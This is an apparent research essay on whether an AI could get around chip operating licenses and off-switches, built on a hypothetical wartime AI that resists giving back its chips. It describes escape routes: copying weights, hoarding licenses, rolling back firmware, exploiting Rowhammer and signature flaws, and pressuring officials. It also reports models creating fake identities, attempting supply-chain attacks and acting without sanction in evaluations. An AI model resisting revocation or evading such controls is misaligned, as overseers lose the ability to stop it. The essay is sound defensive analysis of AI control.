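# Could a capable AI get around a license or off-switch built into the chips it runs on?

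## What would it mean to revoke an AI's chips?

Training a large AI model, or running one at any useful scale, takes thousands of specialized chips called AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed building a control into each chip so that it works only while an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. Much of this work grew out of American export controls and was aimed at smugglers. The same control could in principle stop an AI system that its owners no longer trust, but this is harder because the AI may administer the machines that contain the control.

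In one scenario, a government at war gives an AI system 10,000 chips and wide authority over them. The AI assigns the work, installs updates, configures the network and moves jobs off failed servers, and nobody reviews each step because that takes time. After the war the government wants the chips back, and the AI acts to keep them. Its reason matters little here. It may need computing power for a goal its designers did not intend, or it may have concluded that the war is not over. People can still cut the power if they can find every building, get in, and do so before the AI has moved elsewhere. A control built into the chips is appealing because it might work even when people can't cut the power.

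### Stop commands and lapsing permission

One way to revoke the chips is to send an order to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes several such measures. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. Axios also notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many of them, so there is no single place to switch it off.

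Controls like these suit an agent that works inside infrastructure someone else runs. In the wartime case, the shutdown command has to cross a network that the AI configures and reach a server that the AI administers. The AI can drop the command and make the server falsely report that the shutdown succeeded. Proving that the command is genuine doesn't help, because the AI can block genuine commands too.

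The alternative is to give the chip permission to run that expires unless it is renewed. A prepaid electricity meter works this way, cutting the power when the credit runs out without the utility having to send anyone. To revoke a chip, the authority stops renewing its permission. No message has to reach the chip, and an AI that blocks the network only prevents its own next renewal.

Relying on permissions to expire has drawbacks, and the first is delay. Suppose each permission lasts 30 days and the government changes its mind one day after a renewal. The AI keeps all 10,000 chips for another 29 days, or about 7 million chip-hours of computing, and has advance notice of the cutoff. Shorter terms reduce the delay, but a cut cable or an attack on the authority's servers would then soon stop chips that nobody wanted to stop. A government at war would be especially worried about that risk, so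 it would be tempted to grant long terms, or a stock of renewals in advance, just as it was handing over control. A stop command is faster and more selective when it gets through, so a sensible authority would want both stop commands and expiring permissions.

The term "operating license," as applied to AI chips, goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its software and, where required, its license were valid and up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. A later CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), describes a variant called offline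 licensing, in which the chip uses up its license as it computes and slows down or turns off when the license runs out.

CNAS wrote chiefly about export controls and described international agreements on AI as a later use. It used "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, which could be an ordinary company evading a regulation. Two years later, Axios presented the same design as a possible "ultimate kill switch" for AI systems themselves.

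### From the authority to the chip

A license travels along a short chain, and most of the technical terms in this subject name either a link in it or a check on it:

licensing authority → network → host → firmware → the chip's arithmetic units

The licensing authority decides on renewals and holds the secret key that makes a license valid. The host is the server around the chip, with its main processor, its operating system and the small management controller that lets staff run it remotely. Firmware is the low-level software on the chip's own control processors. A full renewal would go roughly as follows.

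1. At the factory, the chipmaker fixes a secret key in each chip, along with a means of recognizing software that the chipmaker has approved. This hardware and these keys are the root of trust, on which every later check rests.
2. When the chip powers up, a check known as secure boot lets only firmware with an approved signature run. A signature is a number that the holder of a secret signing key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from that holder and that nobody has changed it since. Nobody can sign a different message without the secret key.
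3. The firmware finds that its license is missing or nearly used up. It prepares a request containing the chip's identity and a nonce, a number that it will use only once.
4. The host sends the request across the network.
5. The authority decides. It may first require remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs a license for that chip, that nonce and a set amount of time or work.
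6. The host passes the license back to the chip. The firmware checks the signature and compares the nonce with the one it sent. A copy of last month's license fails the comparison, so the host cannot feed the chip the same license twice.
7. If no valid license arrives before the old one runs out, the chip stops accepting work or slows to a crawl.

In the wartime case, the AI has administrator control of the host, or host privilege, so every request and every license passes through it in steps 4 and 6. It can read, delay or discard them. It cannot write its own license because it lacks the signing key, and discarding licenses only makes the chips stop working sooner. The scheme relies on the host only to deliver messages, so in principle it still works when a hostile AI controls the host.

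This works only if the root of trust, secure boot and the final check can all resist an attacker who can send the chip any input at any time. CNAS judged that existing technologies needed hardening before anyone relied on them against determined opponents, and that commercial versions do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Chips in 2024 had only some parts of the design. CNAS estimated that leading firms could supply adequate hardware security after 18 months to four years of work.

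### What would count as getting around it

The most direct way for the AI to get around a revocation is to keep the same 10,000 chips running without a valid license. To do this, it would have to find a flaw in the firmware, get someone to alter the circuits, or deceive the authority with a false attestation. Most published chip-security research is relevant to this kind of circumvention, and better engineering can make it less likely.

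The AI could also run on other chips. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. If the AI copies its weights to chips that have no license check before its own licenses lapse, the original chips will all stop on schedule, but the AI will keep running. No improvement to the 10,000 chips would prevent this, because the risk depends on how many other chips in the world lack the check. CNAS noted that a small number of allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would have to agree to put the mechanism in all new ones. Such an agreement would not change chips that had already been sold.

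The AI would also keep its chips if its license were renewed. An official might sign because the AI has deceived, bribed or threatened someone, or an intruder might steal the signing key and issue licenses without the official. In either case, the chips would work as designed. It is not always clear whether a renewal counts as circumvention. If the government looks at the facts and freely decides to leave the AI in charge, nobody has circumvented the license. But if the AI has spent the war making hospitals and power stations depend on those chips, so that no minister dares refuse the next renewal, the license has failed as a means of control, even though no one lied or broke a rule.

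Circumvention can also be partial. An AI might keep 500 of the 10,000 chips, or keep all of them for an extra month. Whether this matters depends on what it can do with the computing power.

### What exists as of December 2026

Attestation is the most mature piece of the chain. CNAS reported in 2024 that Google already verified remotely that chips in its data centers were uncompromised, and that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sold chips with many of the features that licensing would need. Location verification is less settled. It estimates roughly where a chip is, usually from how long the chip's signed replies take to arrive. Tools for tracking chips are spreading, though. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and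 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Licensing that disables an AI chip outright remains a proposal, though CNAS reports that some firms offer licenses that let them remotely deactivate certain features of a chip. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip. They claimed, citing unnamed American AI experts, that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, Fortune (2025) reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with CNAS's finding, some months earlier, that no widely deployed technology could keep an unauthorized user from running an exported AI chip. It does show that foreign buyers may distrust any chip that someone abroad can turn off.

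American legislation has moved toward locating chips and away from disabling them. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after sale and to keep them from booting if they lacked a proper license under export controls. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which followed, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, but it included disabling them only as a possibility. The Commerce Department would first study additional mechanisms, including ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. If it judged any of these appropriate, it would have to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study.

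The House version cleared committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the main deadline had by then been extended from 180 days to one year. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, signal-based location checks, and other methods that give significant confidence. It drops the study of modifying illicit chips and adds a rule against reading the section as directing the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, with a "kill switch"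 as the first example. It also exempts chips inside the United States from the requirements.

The Chip Security Act would let US officials learn where a diverted chip was but give them no way to deactivate it, according to Infobae. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. She wrote in early December 2026 that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the Act to the final defense package. She relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

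In the wartime case, then, the Act would do little if its final text follows the June version. It would not apply to 10,000 chips in an American data center. If the chips were in an allied country, the government might learn through the Act's requirements that someone had moved them.

Foster has since returned to his second aim and intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with verification before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He also said in the interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," although they never put it in writing and the chip industry's trade association had called the mandates "potentially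 infeasible." They were discussing the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, so the exchange is weak evidence about licensing. His plan also leaves open whether a license would expire while a chip is running. The government would need licenses that expire to revoke chips already in use, because a check at connection would only keep out chips that never had permission.

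## What access and skill would the AI have?

In the wartime case, the government makes the AI the server's administrator, so it doesn't have to break in first, as most attackers do. Whether that access is enough depends on which part of the license chain the AI has to reach. Five levels of access matter here.

1. A program on the accelerator. The AI can send work to the chip, as any customer of a cloud company can. Someone else administers the server and controls the driver, the software through which the host's operating system runs the chip.
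2. Host privilege. The AI administers the server around the chip. It can replace the driver, restart the chip, and intercept licenses on their way to it.
3. Control of firmware updates and management controllers across a fleet. Management controllers can cut a server's power or reinstall its software even when the main operating system is down. At this level the AI decides which approved firmware each of the 10,000 chips runs, and it can make the same change everywhere within hours. It still cannot write firmware of its own that would pass secure boot.
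4. Physical work. Robots or willing people open servers for the AI, attach equipment to the boards, or take chips to a laboratory.
5. Reach into the licensing authority. The AI can get into the authority's computers, use its signing key, or influence the officials who approve renewals.

Each of the first three levels includes the ones before it. The last two are separate, and an AI could reach the licensing authority over the internet without anyone opening a server. In the wartime case, the AI has the first two levels and most of the third from its first day, because it needs them to install updates and move jobs off failed servers.

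Some Level 4 work would be much easier to arrange than the rest. Data centers already employ technicians who replace parts when software reports a fault, so an AI that runs a data center could probably get a card swapped or a cable moved with an ordinary work order. Altering the circuits inside a chip takes rare equipment and specialists, who would probably ask why the change was needed.

A government could also limit the AI's access to level 1 by letting it run only as a program on chips that human staff administer. Staff would then have to handle every update and failed server, and the government would lose much of the speed that made the AI attractive.

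### The attackers that designers had in mind

Designers of chip controls usually start by describing whom they want to stop, and so far they have mostly described smugglers, companies and states. All of these have people who can carry a chip into a laboratory.

CNAS argued that the defenses a chip needs depend on whether its setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. An online essay, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, roughly matches these three settings to three kinds of product. Firmware updates for existing chips could arrive within months but would give only weak guarantees. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference, would be enough where inspectors can visit. Tamper-proof hardware would have to withstand attacks by a state even without inspections, and would take four to eight years to develop, based on the essay's interpretation of CNAS's estimates.

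Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial firms trying to avoid license costs or reporting duties would mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or a mistake in the code that checks licenses. Well-funded groups outside government could add some physical attacks using equipment that anyone can buy, such as measuring a chip's power use to learn its secrets or disturbing its voltage while it checks a license. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari thinks the bigger danger from a state is a back door inserted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then carry it.

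*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) mainly considers a project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in secret. It also considers a more ambitious case, in which a state holds the chips and attacks them openly. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who unlocks a handful has not defeated it. That threshold happens to match the size of the wartime fleet.

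Ansari's commercial firm works mostly at levels 2 and 3 of the five, and the other attackers also work at level 4. Petrie leaves defending against level 5, including theft of the signing key, to the system around the chip.

Some of these defenses also count on the attacker's fear of getting caught. Ansari's standard for states is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the assumption explicit. It argues that countries in an agreement would want to hide any cheating, so they will refrain if

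chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

This works less well against an AI that is about to lose its chips anyway. Suppose it learns that the authority will not renew its license, which has 29 days left. If it attacks the chips, it could keep them indefinitely, and it would lose at most 29 days of computing if the authority caught it and managed to cut them off at once. Even certain detection might not deter it, and it has less to lose each day. Ansari's standard for the first two groups, that circumvention should cost more than compliance, has the same weakness, since this AI would lose everything it is trying to keep if it complied. Deterrence should work better earlier in the war, while the AI still expects renewals and a suspicious incident could end them.

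### What changes when the attacker is an AI

An AI can run many copies of itself around the clock, have each one examine a different part of the driver or firmware, and share whatever one copy finds with the rest. This AI would also start out knowing more about how the chips' software behaves than a chip smuggler would, because it has run that software throughout the war and has the configuration files and a record of every fault.

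It also has 10,000 chips to practice on. Losing 50 of them to failed experiments would reduce its computing power by 0.5%. If it found a flaw in one chip's firmware, an attack using that flaw would probably work on every other chip of that model with the same firmware.

Physical attacks don't spread in this way because someone has to repeat the work on each chip, so the AI's lack of hands matters most here. If a skilled technician needed a day per chip, 100 technicians would need 100 days to get through the fleet, and all of them would have to keep the work secret.

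The AI's other handicap is that it runs on the hardware it is attacking. Unlike a thief, who can ruin one chip and try another, an AI that sends a faulty change to the whole fleet may shut itself down, leaving nothing to undo the mistake unless it has kept a copy elsewhere. Some proposed designs would make mistakes even harder to undo. Ansari describes one that permanently disables a chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it when it detects tampering. The AI would therefore have good reason to test changes on a few chips at a time, which would give up some of its advantage in speed.

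### From a program on the chip to control of the host

To keep the AI at level 1, the government would be relying on the barrier between a program on the chip and the host around it. A series of attacks from the University of Toronto shows that this barrier can fail on some Nvidia cards. The attacks use an effect called Rowhammer. Memory holds each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells, and rapid, repeated access to one row can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to change.

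*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such flips on an Nvidia card, the RTX A6000. The attacker only had to run a program on the card, and the flips reduced the accuracy of an AI model that shared the card's memory. Flips were rare, at about 16 per gigabyte. Error-correcting code (ECC), an optional setting, stopped the attack by storing extra bits so that the card could repair any single flip.

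Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used the same kind of flip to take over the whole machine. Their attack again needed only an ordinary program on an A6000 with ECC off. It gave them control of all the card's memory, where they could read cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They then gained administrator rights on the host, even with its IOMMU (the hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a card can touch) turned on. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached the host, but with the IOMMU off. Turning on ECC blocked all three attacks, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. ECC can slow a card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory.

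*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC too. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same small block of memory, which is more than ECC can repair. The team also tried the attack with ECC on, using one A6000. An ordinary program took about four days to find usable weak spots, then less than two minutes to gain control of the card's memory. From there it obtained administrator rights on the host. One weak spot, a triple flip that ECC did not detect, allowed this even with the IOMMU on. The team judged 26 others usable, but could reach the host from those only with the IOMMU off, because the card stops all programs within about 10 milliseconds of detecting an error it cannot repair.

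The same experiment suggests what an AI would risk by attacking its own hardware. About once an hour, the A6000 hit an error it could not repair, which made the card unusable until it was reset. Within 18 hours, the card had run out of spare rows in one part of its memory and flagged itself as defective.

TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that Nvidia was not distributing a patch. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row. They also suggest administrators watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, which helps only if the attacker isn't the administrator.

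All four affected models are workstation cards, not data center accelerators like the H100. The team saw no flips on the other cards it tried, including the A10, L4 and L40, which are common in servers, and the A30. Only the A30 had high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that the largest AI chips use, and the cards tried did not include the H100 or its successors. The team could not tell whether the unaffected cards are immune or need a more sophisticated attack. *GPUBreach* points out that Nvidia's security notice suggests several generations may be affected, including the H100's.

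These attacks would add little for the wartime AI, which already has host privilege, and they don't produce a valid license. But they matter to a government that wants to keep the AI at level 1. The barrier has already failed in the laboratory on the four workstation models. It would be unwise to assume it holds on an H100 just because nobody in this series has broken it there.

### Measured skill at breaking in

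An AI that lacks level 3 or level 5 would have to break into other machines to get it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill with cyber ranges, which are controlled simulations of real-world networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion that ends with the attacker controlling a company's whole network.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over previous frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities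 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and the rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. But even the lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In a real network, staff might notice the first failure and lock the attacker out. The two ranges don't help much in judging how likely that is. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defenses, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

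The Last Ones is probably a fair model of the licensing authority's office network, where officials read email and approve renewals, but a much poorer model of an AI chip. To get past the license check itself, the AI would probably need to find a new flaw in software that the chipmaker has tried hard to secure.

Evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough in this respect to start a program costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. That is a reasonable objection to some of the alarm, but it is little evidence of what an AI could do with months to study machines that it administers. AISI also tests models on 95 narrower tasks, including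 some in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

The closest published test to an attack on a license check may be one by the security company Irregular. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra objectives to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting a flaw or prescribing a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A good license check might well belong in that category, though nobody has published a test of one.

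### Would it use these skills unasked?

Ranges and benchmarks measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. The wartime AI would have to attack against its owners' wishes, and there is some evidence on that too. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent evaluations, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against people who maintain open-source software. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. One way for an AI without level 3 to get it would be to attack the supplier of a fleet's management tools like this.

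OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the company's own figures, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, which OpenAI described in the accompanying system card. The two sets of results appear to come from different tests, so both may be accurate. For a government about to hand over 10,000 chips, the concern raised by the independent findings outweighs the reassurance from OpenAI's figures, because the findings suggest that good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

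Sol has also crossed a boundary outside a simulation. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for 122 runs, and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reported that Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI says one possible cause is that it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. The incident may therefore reflect unclear instructions more than defiance, but an AI with wide authority in a war would also have many unclear instructions.

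### Firmware and physical work

None of these tests covers the firmware of an AI chip. The wartime AI would have the firmware files, since it installs them, but normally only in compiled form, and the chipmaker may encrypt parts of them. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW confirmed Mythos Preview's strength in analyzing source code, which the AI would lack here. Reverse engineering can partly make up for that, and AI has already found a flaw in server firmware, as the next section describes. But a failed attempt may leave the chip unusable, whereas a failed attempt on a cyber range can simply be run again.

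The tests don't cover physical work either. A model might know how to disturb a chip's voltage at the right moment, but it would still have to get a technician to do it, work out from the technician's description what went wrong, and improve the next attempt. Nobody has published a success rate for that. For level 4, the best available guide is still what Petrie and Ansari expect of skilled people with their own laboratory. An AI working through hired technicians would probably do worse at first.

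## Could software alone defeat a license enforced by firmware?

The quickest way to put a license check on AI chips would be a firmware update, because the chipmaker could send it to chips that customers already own. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version he could. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that chips could have it within a year. To defeat this design without touching the hardware, the wartime AI would have to make the chips accept licenses they shouldn't or skip the check.

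### How the firmware design works

A license in this design is a small signed file that contains the identity of one chip, a license number, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer) that the chip may run. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which last a little under seven days at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

1. The owner collects the identity numbers of the chips and sends them to the regulator, perhaps with a statement of where the chips are and what they are for. Email would do for chips with no network connection.
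2. If the regulator approves, it signs one or more licenses for each chip. The chipmaker could pass these on from its existing servers, so the regulator would not have to run a large network service.
3. When a chip starts, secure boot checks its firmware. The firmware then looks for a license in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
4. The firmware makes four checks. The license must name this chip, and its number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable (a negative number fails, for example). The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker's signature on the firmware protects it from changes.
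5. If the license passes, the firmware records its number as used, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip work.
6. The allowance counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation.

Petrie uses these license numbers to stop the host from reusing an old license. He keeps a nonce as a fallback for chips that cannot securely record which numbers they have used. Such a chip would need new permission from the regulator every time it started.

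*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licenses that instead allow a set number of operations or memory transfers. Slowing the chip when a license ends, rather than halting it, would be less disruptive for an honest owner whose renewal came late, but it would also let the wartime AI keep using 10,000 chips at reduced speed.

### The three features it depends on

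The first is firmware verification, the part of secure boot that rejects firmware the chipmaker hasn't signed. Without verification, the AI could delete the license check from a copy of the firmware and install that copy on every chip.

Verifying the firmware's signature isn't enough, because the chipmaker also signed the firmware it released before the license check existed. The AI could reinstall that older version, and its signature would still be valid. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can only go up.

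The third feature is non-volatile memory that an attacker can't alter. The chip needs it to record which licenses it has used and to store its own identity. If the AI could change the record, it could run a chip forever on one license. If it could change the identities, it could give all 10,000 chips the same identity and run the whole fleet on a single license. Signing the record would not be enough, because the AI could save a copy from before a license was used and restore it later.

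Petrie prefers to keep the record in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but can't restore. He guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses up one fuse, 100 fuses would last nearly two years with weekly licenses but only 100 days with daily ones. An authority that wanted daily licenses would probably have to use the nonce instead.

Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 that the chip already has all three features, though he couldn't tell how much of the protected memory is free.

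Ordinary computers show what can happen without rollback protection. Most PCs and servers start with firmware that follows a standard called UEFI, and Secure Boot is its version of the start-up check. Linux machines pass the check using a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs. The security company ESET found 11 old shims, at least one of them from 2013, that still had valid signatures although Microsoft knew they were defective, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026). Anyone able to choose a machine's start-up program, as an administrator usually can, could use one of these shims to get past Secure Boot. The attack worked even on fully patched systems because Microsoft's list of revoked programs didn't include the shims, according to CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that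 coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The fix is to add them. In June 2026, the center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) reported the same weakness in start-up programs signed by other companies.

A ratchet is easier to maintain than a list because raising it once rejects every earlier release, but someone has to raise it. Under Petrie's plan, chip owners would install the licensing firmware, raise the ratchet, and then prove through attestation that they had done both. In the wartime case, the AI would be doing this work and could leave the old firmware in place. The government should therefore install the firmware and raise the ratchet itself before it hands over the chips.

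### How much computing a revoked license leaves

Even if the government does this and the check works perfectly, the AI keeps whatever its last licenses allow, which depends on what they measure and how long they last.

A license could expire on a calendar date, even if it had not been used, which is what an authority wants. But the chip would need a source for the date, usually the host, and the AI could set the host's clock back to keep using an expired license. The chip could have its own clock instead, but that would need protection from tampering and a power supply that lasts while the server is off.

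A counter avoids the problem because it needs nothing from outside the chip. The AI could make a license last more days by slowing the chip down, but it would get no more computing from the license. Petrie chose to count clock cycles because they track time in use closely and every AI chip can count them. A chip also probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if the clocks disagree.

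A counter's weakness is that an unused license never expires, so the AI could request more licenses than it needs and save them for when renewals stop. Petrie suggests that regulators require attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. Honest owners would still want a few spares, because in his basic design a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it powers off. For example, a chip that restarts two days into a weekly license loses the remaining five days.

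To put numbers on this, suppose the 10,000 chips run on seven-day licenses with no spares, and the government revokes them one day after a renewal. Six days remain on each chip, or 60,000 chip-days in all. Suppose also that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The AI then has

60,000 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

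left to use. That is about a tenth of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI has estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵. The table repeats the sum for other terms.

| Licenses | When the government revokes | Chip-days left | Operations left | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Just after a renewal | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | One-sixtieth |
| Seven days | One day after a renewal | 60,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | One-tenth |
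| 30 days | One day after a renewal | 290,000 | 1 × 10²⁵ | One-half |
| 90 days, issued in advance | One day after issue | 890,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | One and a half times |

An AI about to lose its chips might run copies of itself to work on keeping the chips, instead of training a new model. If each copy occupies eight chips, the fleet runs 1,250 copies, and in six days they get about 20 years of combined working time. A one-day license would cut that to less than three and a half years. Eight chips can usually handle many tasks at once, so the real totals could be much larger. Even the shortest license in the table leaves a capable AI some time to act, and the authority should assume that the AI will use it.

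Shorter licenses are also more likely to stop chips that nobody meant to stop. If each chip requests its next license when half the current one remains, the authority's servers could be down for three and a half days before any chip with a seven-day license stopped, but only 12 hours with one-day licenses. A group of 10,000 chips would also need 3.65 million renewals a year with daily licenses, compared with about 520,000 with weekly ones. If one renewal in 100,000 failed by mistake, daily licensing would wrongly stop about 36 chips a year and weekly licensing about five, and even one stopped chip can stall a job that runs across thousands.

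Petrie proposes letting each chip store several licenses and letting the regulator choose how many. But every spare license would give the AI more computing after the wartime government ordered a revocation. A week's supply seems a reasonable compromise if the authority can keep its servers running under attack. If the government issued the 90-day stock instead, it could not stop the chips quickly by withholding licenses.

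### Flaws in firmware that the chipmaker has approved

A valid signature on the firmware doesn't show that the code is correct. A bug in the approved version could let the AI run its chips without a license while leaving every signature intact.

Petrie lists two points where software alone might defeat the license. The firmware has to keep comparing the meter with the allowance, and an attacker might find a way to use the chip that avoids the comparison. An attacker might also be able to disable the halt. He says the defenses depend on how the chipmaker builds each part, so there is little to test until someone builds such a system.

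Such a flaw would probably work across the whole fleet. For that reason, Rohlf (2024) argues in an essay on chip controls that a control has to force attackers to do costly work on each chip, such as using custom equipment to extract a different secret key from every one. He also expects that a state could extract the firmware and study it, however well the chipmaker disguised the code. The wartime AI would not need to extract the firmware, because it would already have the files.

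A license check could be unusually sound because it amounts to four comparisons and a counter, and engineers can test such a small program far more thoroughly than a large one. Petrie also recommends outside auditors, independent attempts to break the system, and rewards for people who report flaws. But the same control processor may run a lot of other firmware, some of which has to accept commands from the host continually. A mistake anywhere in that code might give the AI a way to reach the check.

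Software can also get past the signature check itself. In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw in how its management controllers checked new firmware. The security company Binarly then found a way around the fix, and a similar flaw in other products, according to SC Media's *Supermicro fixes patch bypass affecting BMC firmware image authentication*. Either flaw let an attacker install altered firmware that the controller accepted as genuine. On one motherboard, the second flaw also let the attacker restore an older version. Maruccia explains in *Supermicro servers hit by critical vulnerabilities that allow undetectable malware attacks* that the attacker first needed control of the management controller, and that security software on the server would not detect the altered firmware. Supermicro published a list of affected boards and fixed versions in September 2025. These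 were not AI chips, but the wartime AI would have from the start the access that Binarly's attack required.

One advantage of firmware over circuits is that the chipmaker can sometimes repair it after sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and that replacing the chips could involve millions of expensive parts.

The wartime case removes much of this advantage because the AI installs the updates. When the chipmaker releases a corrected version, the AI can leave the flawed one running. The authority could respond by refusing licenses to any chip that doesn't prove it has the correction. That works unless the AI has already learned to use the flaw to skip the license check, in which case it no longer needs licenses. The AI could learn about the flaw from the correction itself, by comparing the new firmware with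 the old. Petrie points out that attackers could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip that nobody updates. He had uncooperative owners in mind, but an AI administrator that wants to keep its chips is in the same position.

One partial remedy is to have human staff install firmware updates without the AI's involvement. The AI would keep its privileged access to the host, but it could no longer choose which approved version the chips run. It might still interfere with updates installed through the host, so staff would need a separate route to the chips.

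### The flaw that AI found in server firmware

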